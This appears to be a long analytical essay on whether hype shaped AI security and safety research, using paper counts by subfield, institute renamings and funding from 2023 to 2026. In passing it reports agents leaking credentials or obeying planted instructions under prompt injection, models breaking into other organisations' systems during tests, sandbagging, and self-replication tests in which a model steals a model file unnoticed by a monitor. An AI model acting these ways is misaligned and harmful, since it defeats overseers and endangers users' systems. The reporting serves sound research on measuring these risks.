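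Prompt injection can do harm even when it rarely succeeds. An agent that holds passwords and reads thousands of messages can cause serious damage by obeying just one attacker. Nakibly and Babo cite demonstrations in which researchers got commercial coding agents to reveal credentials.

### Are language models repeating the pattern?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the situation is now worse than it was with images. Researchers could easily check whether a model had mislabelled a photograph, but they often disagree about whether a text is harmful. They commonly have another language model judge, which can itself be wrong or open to attack. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test. As with images, the first evaluations of several defences overestimated how well they worked.

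The earlier pattern is therefore repeating in the testing of defences, and laboratory attacks are again more sophisticated than most real ones. But people began attacking language models almost as soon as the public could use them, and researchers have since counted those attacks on a large scale. Companies also seem less likely to expect a single complete fix. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

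### Hype, measurement or academic incentives?

Hype does not explain why researchers concentrated on tiny pixel changes while criminals were using misspelled phishing pages. Excitement about deep learning probably drew researchers into the field, and 78 of the 88 conference papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed considered only deep-learning methods. But it could have supported research on any attack against those models. Alarm in industry is also an unlikely cause, because practitioners remained sceptical as the number of papers grew.

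Ease of measurement explains the choice better. A limit of 8/255 gave researchers a shared problem and a number to improve, whereas nobody had a comparable score for how ingenious a phishing attack was. This mattered because academic researchers need results that reviewers will accept. That need may also explain why attack papers outnumbered defence papers. Ease of measurement cannot explain this alone, since both kinds of paper use the same score.

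However, ease of measurement cannot explain why the field then moved from images to language models, whose security problems Rando and colleagues consider harder to define, solve and evaluate. The popularity of chatbots and the publicity about them apparently mattered more than convenience. Some of that attention may have been hype, but many people were using the systems and some were already attacking them, so researchers had good reasons to move. In this case, attention probably drew researchers toward a hard failure mode, contrary to what premise 3 predicts.

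The earlier mismatch supports only part of premise 3. Researchers did favour a threat that was easy to demonstrate, but not because of inflated expectations. This preference had a limited effect on security research as a whole, since the 88 papers were less than 6% of the 1,549 that the four conferences accepted. If other work suffered, it was most likely research on protecting whole AI systems, which robust accuracy does not measure.

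## What AI safety researchers study

While security researchers were moving from images to chatbots, AI safety papers went from being rare at the main machine-learning conferences to making up about one paper in twelve. If premise 3 is right, most of the new papers should be about threats that are easy to picture, demonstrate or count.

In 2026 a group of researchers counted the safety papers at three of these conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. They defined safety narrowly, as work on the most advanced systems and on models whose aims differ from what people intended. The language model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

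| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found almost the same pattern in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language technology and AI ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The two counts are not fully independent, because they used similar definitions and language models from the same developer, DeepSeek. But Silva also ran a sample through a Google model, and the results matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as possible safety or ethics research.

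### Did ChatGPT start the surge?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Submissions for ICLR 2023 had closed that September, and those for ICML 2023 closed in January, so hardly any papers at either could have been a response to it. NeurIPS 2023 closed in May. So 2024 was the first year in which all three conferences could fill with research begun after the release, and safety's share of papers rose that year from 1.5% to 4.2%.

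The jump appears earlier in data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, as we would expect if the long review process delayed it at the conferences. ETO tracks many kinds of research articles, some of which are published much faster than conference papers. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially large increase in 2023.

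The timing fits premise 2, but it can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the technology. ChatGPT drew attention to AI and gave researchers a much more capable system to test. In February 2023 Meta released Llama, a language model that academics could run and inspect on their own computers. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) estimates that generative AI grew from about 15% of papers at leading conferences in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. Safety papers would have multiplied even if they had only kept pace with language models, but their share grew about sixfold over the same years, while generative AI's grew a little more than threefold.

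The total number of papers was also rising. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that output at five large conferences grew most in 2023–2025, but did not investigate why.

Most of the new safety papers came from people outside the organisations that specialise in the subject. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 were, or about 16%. The researchers who counted these links estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the conclusion. Specialist grants therefore cannot directly explain most of the growth. Ordinary machine-learning researchers probably took up the subject because language models had become important, safety had become fashionable, or both.

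### Which problems get papers

The three-conference count divides its 2,328 safety papers as follows:

| Subfield | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand hostile inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its faults | 286 |
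| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise models on tasks people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could cause severe harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch models for misbehaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study groups of AI systems | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims | 34 |
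| Agent foundations | Develop theories of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Study rules and institutions | 26 |
| Control | Limit the harm from a model that may be working against its users | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict and plan for AI progress | 8 |
| Model organisms | Give a model a fault on purpose, to study it | 5 |
| Biological risk | Study AI's role in biological attacks | 3 |
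| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems have interests | 2 |

The top and bottom of the table contradict premise 3. Interpretability is a hard problem that rarely produces a dramatic event, yet it has more papers than any other subfield. A biological attack planned with a chatbot is easy to picture, and governments and AI companies have warned about it for years, but only three papers are mainly about it.

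Other rows support the premise. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together have 584 papers, a quarter of the total, and a successful attack is easy to demonstrate. Scheming and control have 43, although a model that hides its aims is among the hardest failures to detect. However, lack of publicity can't explain why there are so few papers on scheming, since machines that deceive their makers are common in films.

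How easily a topic can be measured explains more of the table than how much publicity it gets. Silva found that 94% of safety papers use automated scores as evidence, while only about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on systems in use. Interpretability suits this way of working. A student can examine a small model, identify the part that represents a particular concept, and publish the result without knowing whether the method would reveal deception in a large model. To study scheming, researchers first need a model capable of it and a situation where scheming would benefit the model. Even then, they may not be able to tell whether the model was scheming or made a mistake.

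The number of papers on a hard problem therefore overstates how much work addresses its hardest part. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine AI companies, some reviewers questioned the emphasis on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". One form of alignment training, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and is now a standard way to make chatbots useful, so some of those 457 papers may be as much about improving products as about preventing harm.

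### How the mix changed

The mix of papers before the surge provides a baseline for premise 3. Silva gives shares for 2020 and 2025, from which the approximate number of papers follows:

| Type of safety work | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models, mainly interpretability | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (417 papers) |
| Attacking, defending, training and testing models | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (769 papers) |
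| Agent foundations | 18% (6 papers) | 1% (8 papers) |

These figures are weaker evidence for the premise than they first appear. Work with results that are easy to demonstrate more than tripled its share, while the share of research aimed at understanding models fell. But the amount of research on understanding models still grew about twentyfold. Only agent foundations, the most theoretical of the three areas and the hardest to score, did not grow.

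The three-conference count shows nearly the opposite trend. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023, which suggests researchers moved toward the harder problem.

The conflict most likely arises because Silva counts attacks on language models as safety research but attacks on ordinary image classifiers as reliability, a separate category. This excludes much of the early work on altered photographs, so interpretability dominates what remains. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would also appear in Silva's figures as new to safety, despite doing much the same work. The 2020 baseline includes only 34 papers, too few to settle the matter.

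### What the conferences miss

The three-conference count excludes workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where its researchers say much safety work appears. For example, it would not include Anthropic's account of how its Claude models broke into real systems, because the company published it on its own website.

This matters most for the smallest subfields. Anyone who finds that a chatbot can guide a novice through making a pathogen has a good reason not to publish the details, and AI companies usually describe such tests in the documents they release with new models. Each paper also counts towards only one subfield, so some of the 55 papers on dangerous capabilities may concern biology. Control is a young subject, and much of the work has come from a few specialist organisations that often publish online.

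Finding only three papers on biological risk therefore suggests that few of the thousands of academics who joined the field after 2022 chose the topic, but it is weak evidence that the danger gets little attention overall.

### Deskilling and addiction

Technical researchers and AI companies give almost no attention to some harms from AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that this is true of deskilling, in which people lose abilities by leaving tasks to AI, and of addiction to chatbots.

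Researchers first searched technical documents published between 2022 and 2025 on seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They used keywords on topics such as hate speech, weapons, false information and mental health, then read the passages to check that the words were used in the relevant sense. Discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start. Cyber attacks and weapons gained attention in the last two years of the period. Deskilling and addiction hardly featured.

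They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-technology conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten concerned threats to cognitive or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

Both problems meet the definition of a hard failure mode. A skill fades over months, and no single answer from the chatbot is at fault. The evidence that AI causes such harm is still limited. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study in which doctors who had grown used to AI help became worse at examining patients' bowels without it. In another study, of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users over four weeks, those who spent the most time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. That may be because lonely people use chatbots more, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most of the research they review can't separate cause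 from effect.

They propose five reasons for the neglect:

1. Regulation: companies deal first with harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
2. Corporate incentives: customers want answers they can trust, but a chatbot that told people to log off would lose business.
3. Tangibility: anyone can recognise a violent image, while dependence develops over many conversations.
4. Easy progress: academics need to publish, so they choose problems on which they expect results.
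5. Capture: universities follow the industry's agenda because companies have the money, computers and staff.

Chalkidis and Søgaard did not test these five explanations, and they say the list relies heavily on their own perception. None of the explanations is hype, and the third and fourth are essentially about ease of measurement.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The comparison allows a rough test of whether commercial incentives are the main obstacle to studying neglected harms. If they are, universities should study these harms much more than companies do. This is true for misinformation, the subject of 53 of 3,578 university papers (1.5%) and 8 of 1,527 company papers (0.5%). But the category covering persuasion, flattery,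 addiction and similar behaviour contains 16 university papers and 6 company papers, about 0.4% of each group's output. None of the 22 dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots.

Corporate incentives therefore can't fully explain the neglect of addiction. Either difficulty or capture would explain why both groups avoid the subject. Universities also lack the data, since companies keep the records of what users say to chatbots over months.

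Chalkidis and Søgaard note that newspapers have given these harms considerable attention. If so, publicity did not attract researchers, contrary to what premise 3 suggests. But five of the six press articles that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite appeared after NeurIPS 2025 submissions closed in May 2025, so papers from 2026 and 2027 will be a fairer test of whether publicity attracts researchers. The count of ten is also probably too low, because a keyword search would miss a paper on flattering chatbots whose abstract did not mention dependence or mental health.

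### Research inside the laboratories

Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with the belief that the model itself is the source of danger and that unlikely catastrophes should take priority.

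The second part of that explanation resembles the distraction hypothesis, but the study doesn't separate it from other explanations. A company worried only about lawsuits might also avoid publishing research on the harm its products do.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles whether each publication on three companies' websites was about safety. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to the end of 2025. The share of publications about safety fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic may only mean that its product teams started posting more often. A short blog post counts as much as a long paper, so the three companies' shares are not comparable.

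Publications are also a poor measure of effort inside a company because companies choose what to publish and when. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that companies published less research in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep results from competitors, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. If a company keeps its work on new capabilities secret but still publishes its safety work, safety's share of its papers will rise even if the company does no more safety work than before. A company could also close a safety team and keep publishing that team's papers for months.

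### How the definition decides the answer

Safety was about 2%, 6% or 12% of AI research, depending on who was counting:

| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Broad, including robustness, explanation and bias | About 2% |
| Three-conference count | Three conferences, 2025 | Narrow, centred on advanced systems | 6.1% |
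| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | Narrow, centred on advanced systems | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading conferences, 2025 | Keywords for any of a long list of harms | About 12% |

Chalkidis and Søgaard find about twice the share that Silva does, largely because they include fairness, hate speech and factual errors. Their general keywords also include "risk" and "threat", which can appear in papers that have little to do with safety. They could not check thousands of papers by hand and were more interested in trends than exact numbers.

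ETO also uses a broad definition, yet its share is the lowest because it divides by a total that includes huge numbers of papers applying AI to other subjects. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, or roughly 10% of the total, which implies about two million AI articles. Over the same period, ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. Safety's share would then be close to 3%. Some of the rise from 2% may come from changes to the database.

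The definition of safety research affects its measured growth even more than its measured size. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share rose by about a third in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count, from 9% to 12%, and sixfold in the three-conference count. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences increased by 29% between 2023 and 2024. The three-conference count of safety papers increased by 266% over the same period. Research on making AI trustworthy in general grew steadily, while work on the newest and most powerful systems surged.

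Researchers can read the same abstracts and still disagree about which papers are safety research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 safety and ethics papers among 102,329, divided almost evenly between the two fields. Silva checked 1,882 papers that they had classified as safety and agreed on only 27%. Silva classified another 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

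The choice of definition also determines whose problems appear neglected. Silva argues that AI safety ignores harm to Black people, and found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva acknowledges that the number is low partly because most research on social bias was classified as ethics. Silva therefore also examined 254 papers focused on race, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others showed that filters for toxic language, which are themselves a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English. Ethics research as a whole rose along with safety research, from about 5% of papers in 2020 to 6% in 2025.

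None of these counts would reliably detect the kind of redirection that happened at the insurance company. Suppose all the academics studying underpaid claims switched to detecting cloned voices. ETO counts research on biased AI systems as safety but excludes the use of AI to fight ordinary crime, so its figures would probably show safety research shrinking. In Silva's figures, ethics research would shrink and safety would stay the same. Neither set of figures would show that the researchers had moved to a more visible threat.

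## How governments, funders and laboratories changed their priorities, 2023 to 2026

Researchers choose their topics, but governments, foundations and AI companies decide much of what they can afford to study. Governments that were alarmed about advanced AI in 2023 were talking mainly about its economic promise by early 2025, and they became worried again in 2026. If disillusionment harms work on hard failure modes, the damage should show up in 2025 or soon after.

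### The alarm of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a more capable model, GPT-4. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, world leaders there concluded that powerful AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes during the summit, according to the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*.

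DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, shows that the release of ChatGPT influenced ministers. DSIT, then Britain's science and technology department, called it a "Sputnik moment". By April 2023, a month before the statement on extinction, the government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce had three jobs: safety research, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening Britain's own AI industry. In November the safety research became the institute, and the department kept the other two jobs. Alarm therefore seems to have affected what the taskforce became more than whether it was funded.

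This redirected effort toward some hard failure modes. DSIT listed four areas for early testing: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Loss of control includes whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it, which is very hard to measure.

It is harder to say whether the alarm was hype. DSIT admitted that the existence of some of the risks was disputed, and no model in 2023 could do the worst things people feared. However, the institute's main task was to find out how dangerous the models were. That can be a sensible use of money when a warning is uncertain, because the results are useful even if the warning is wrong.

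### From safety to opportunity

The next summits had different names. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain said this was because the text did not deal adequately with national security.

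Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, is inconsistent about what the change meant. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", but the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would have a new team on criminal misuse of AI.

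Critics thought the change was real. The headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, is one common reading. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military and security uses.

The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation.

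"Demonstrable" is close to the definition of a visible threat, so this is the clearest official instruction to favour such threats. But Lutnick justified it by complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, not by saying that earlier warnings had failed to come true.

The same statement also told CAISI to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in AI systems from rival countries. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because it is unlikely to include the trigger. Rivalry prompted this instruction, which did not extend to backdoors in American models.

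Two early commentators disagreed about the change to the US AI Safety Institute. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risks toward speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Both wrote soon after the announcement, when they had little more than its wording to judge.

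### What the British institute did next

For the British institute there is now enough evidence to compare the label with the work:

| | As the Safety Institute | As the Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 in the first year | More than 30 in total by December 2025 |
| Research grants | £8.5 million for safety | £5 million for security and £27 million for alignment |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for early testing | One of six risk areas, plus teams on alignment and control |
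| Crime | Part of the work on misuse | A separate team |
| Bias | Part of the planned work on society | Outside its focus |

The pace of testing hardly changed. Ilott and Leung gave the first figure in November 2024, and Beaumont (2025) gave the second 13 months later in *Our 2025 year in review*, so the institute had tested at least 14 more models in about a year. Beaumont, its director, also described new work on two hard failure modes. One project measured early signs that a model could copy itself, and the other looked for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

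The AI Security Institute was also still working on the problem of control when it published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025 (techUK, 2025). The agenda lists six risk areas: cyber attacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. The institute's autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to test for self-replication. In one, a model has to steal a file that contains a model while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

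The institute's grants are the best evidence that its new name is a poor guide to its priorities. In May 2024 it announced £8.5 million for safety research, as Computing reported in *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*. In March 2025 the UK government launched the institute's first fund under the new name, a £5 million programme on security threats such as misuse. The Alignment Project followed four months later with more than £15 million for alignment research, and its funding had grown to £27 million by February 2026.

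According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, and 60 succeeded, or about one in 13. Lack of money therefore probably held back more researchers than lack of interest did. Few of the projects are likely to attract news coverage. Economists at Yale and MIT, for example, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

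However, not all of the £27 million is government money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £12 million that partners added after the launch, and Anthropic, Amazon and several charities also support the project. The figures rule out a collapse in this work after the renaming, but the government may have given alignment even more under the old name.

The AI Security Institute's overall budget stayed nearly flat after it changed its name. The institute reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In June 2025 the government pledged £240 million, according to Out-Law News, and DSIT later confirmed that this covers the four years from 2026–27. That averages £60 million a year, about 9% less than £66 million even before inflation.

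Bias was the topic the institute most clearly dropped. If the insurance company's claims model underpaid customers from one ethnic group, each customer would struggle to notice, and the institute no longer regards such problems as its focus. In 2023 DSIT had proposed testing for systemic discrimination and developing tools to check training data for bias. But Ilott and Leung don't mention work on bias in their account of the first year, so the renaming may have ended a plan rather than much research.

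Britain's turn toward security had also begun before the renaming. In November 2024 ministers announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research to keep ahead in a "new AI arms race" (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). A change in July 2025 may have been larger. Kyle asked the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, to shift its focus to national security and defence, which makes the institute the first place to look for crowding out in Britain. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records a question in Parliament about how the government would protect the institute's other AI research.

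### A smaller institute in America

Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, far less than the British institute's budget of about $88 million a year at the exchange rate of late 2026. In its first year, the American institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and tested new models jointly with the British institute.

After the renaming, CAISI's work reflected the new emphasis on rivalry. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This was useful research on prompt injection, a hard problem, but CAISI chose to evaluate DeepSeek's models because the company was Chinese.

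By late 2026 it was difficult to see what the centre was doing. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as "tiny", with no permanent leader. Its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. It may still be testing models in secret, so the lack of publications doesn't prove that its work has shrunk. But outsiders can no longer check whether it looks at anything beyond demonstrable risks.

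In 2025 the British institute expanded its alignment grants, while the American institute turned toward Chinese models and competitiveness. A worldwide change in expectations should have moved their work in similar ways, since both had seen the same models and headlines. National politics explains the difference better, although the American institute was also more fragile from the start.

### Philanthropic money

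Before governments became involved, a few rich donors paid for much of the research on AI safety outside companies. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese estimated that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The British institute's budget is now almost twice that, though it covers some work that a foundation might not count as safety.

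A second large donor, the FTX Future Fund, began in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By September it had committed about $160 million to causes that included AI safety. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, and FTX went bankrupt the next day. Some grantees never got their money, and others worried about having to return it. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out which projects it could still afford.

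ChatGPT came out 19 days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Fraud at FTX reduced private money for AI safety just as expectations about AI began to rise sharply. If a chart of grants used to test premise 2 started in 2023, any later growth would look like a response to the alarm about AI, even though some of it would only be recovery from the loss of FTX's money.

On February 6, 2025, days before the Paris summit, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, so it does not seem to have followed the political mood of that year. The 21 topics included backdoors, ways to tell whether models are hiding dangerous behaviour, and theoretical work on how training shapes a model. Many of these are as hard and as obscure as anything on Wei Dai's list of neglected problems, though a call for proposals shows only what a funder wants, which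 may differ from what it ends up paying for.

Much more money for safety may come from the success of AI. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which it compared to the cybersecurity industry. It did not say how it would divide the money or how long it would take to spend it. If even a small part goes to safety, it could exceed everything Open Philanthropy has given to safety.

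The charity's wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares, so this money depends on hopes for AI rather than fears about it. Inflated expectations about AI profits could bring more money to safety work, and a crash could take it away. FTX's grantees were in a similar position. Disillusionment could therefore hurt research on hard failure modes even if every donor still thought that research important.

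### The teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

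Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the 20% of computing power it was promised. Commercial pressure explains these complaints much better than disillusionment does, because OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-4o, the same week and enthusiasm for its products was high.

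Some of the work continued after the team closed. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead similar research, and OpenAI kept other people working on alignment. But specialists are scarce, and a project that needs a fifth of a company's computing power can't simply move to a university. The closure probably did the most harm to research that required the resources the team had been promised.

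OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, but this matters less than the team's name suggests. Its six or seven members mainly explained and promoted the company's mission of benefiting humanity. OpenAI gave them other roles, made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", and called the change routine. The same month, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that OpenAI was giving £5.6 million to Britain's alignment project. Alignment effort that month therefore appears to fall if measured by closed teams and to rise if measured by grants.

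### Did disillusionment reduce safety work?

Enthusiasm for AI cooled most visibly after OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The model had been anticipated for more than two years, and many users were disappointed. Some wanted the previous model back, and commentators asked whether progress had stalled. Within days David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because the predicted rapid leap to superhuman AI had not happened.

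Sacks's post is the best evidence for the part of the claim about disillusionment, because in it a senior official treated an unimpressive product as a reason to dismiss a danger. People were disappointed because they had expected a leap, but the inference was weak, since steady progress was still bringing the more dangerous abilities closer. METR, the independent evaluator, estimated that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, which was in line with the trend of earlier models.

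But the main changes came too early for disillusionment to have caused them. The Superalignment team closed 15 months before GPT-5 was released. The Paris summit and the British renaming came six months before the release, and the American renaming two months before. Hopes for AI were very high at the time. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres, and at the Paris summit France announced €109 billion of investment in AI.

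A different kind of disillusionment, with the warnings of 2023, could have come earlier. No catastrophe had happened by 2025, which may have made it easier for politicians to stop talking about the warnings. This is plausible and would explain why Vance's speech did him so little harm. But neither Kyle nor Lutnick gave it as a reason, and the British institute said in an undated recruitment post that the gap between AI's abilities and the protections against them was "growing fast" (AI Security Institute).

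Work on hard failure modes also did not clearly fall after August 2025. Britain's alignment fund grew from about £15 million to £27 million over the next six months, and safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences continued to rise in 2026. Six months is a short time for budgets to change, though, and new models had ended the disappointment by the spring of 2026. A slump of several years, like the AI winters, would be a much harder test of whether this work would continue.

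Elections best explain the policy reversal in Washington. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day in office, in January 2025, and his administration recast the institute within five months. No discovery about AI in those months would explain the change. Britain also changed governments, in July 2024, but the new ministers kept its own institute.

Geopolitical rivalry helps to explain why both countries emphasised security. Washington's main rival was China. In January 2025, three weeks before Vance's visit to Paris, DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Britain was also worried about Russia. Pat McFadden, the minister who announced the AI security laboratory in November 2024, warned about Russian cyber attacks in the same speech.

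The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from inside OpenAI, where Leike described it directly. Such pressure may also have influenced governments. In the same announcement, the British government renamed the institute and introduced a partnership with Anthropic to improve public services, and ministers linked both to economic growth.

These explanations are partly tied to expectations. Governments race to lead in AI, and companies rush out products, because they expect the technology to be very valuable. High expectations may therefore have indirectly drawn attention away from safety, much as the reactor boom of the 1960s overloaded regulators. But high expectations are the opposite of disillusionment, and they count as hype only if they went beyond the evidence, whereas recent forecasts of AI's capabilities were mostly too low.

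### Concern returns in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. This put pressure on governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That October, Britain announced about £600 million of AI funding, much of it for protection against health and security threats (Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026)). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four main items under security:

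| Purpose | Amount | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting biological threats and preparing countermeasures | £165 million | 40% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% |
| Finding weaknesses in important computer systems | £70 million | 17% |
| Using AI agents for cyber defence | £60 million | 14% |

About 71% of this money goes to biological and cyber threats, which are easy to picture. That supports premise 3 if the baseline is the institute's earlier budget, which covered a wider range of dangers. But other departments were already spending on disease and cyber defence, so the real baseline is unknown. The institute also gets £120 million on top of the £240 million it already had. If the new money covers the same four years, its average budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million a year.

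Much of the biosecurity funding would be useful even if fears about AI proved exaggerated, because better disease surveillance and new countermeasures also help against natural outbreaks. The AI label may have helped public health officials get funding they needed anyway, much as it helps the security chiefs who win money for old projects by presenting them as AI.

The package gives little money to the threat AI poses to jobs, which seems to be the threat ordinary people are most ready to act on. In the American survey of messages about AI, those about jobs did best. HM Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change work. Ministers may know that British voters care about jobs, but they gave larger sums to the problems that concern security officials.

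The break-ins may not have caused the increase. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had abolished DSIT in July and moved the institute into the prime minister's office, so he might have given it more money anyway. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

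If the break-ins did matter, ministers were responding to real events that gave them good reason to expect more. In that case, they were correcting earlier expectations and not responding to hype, although the part of the problem that people could see still got more attention.

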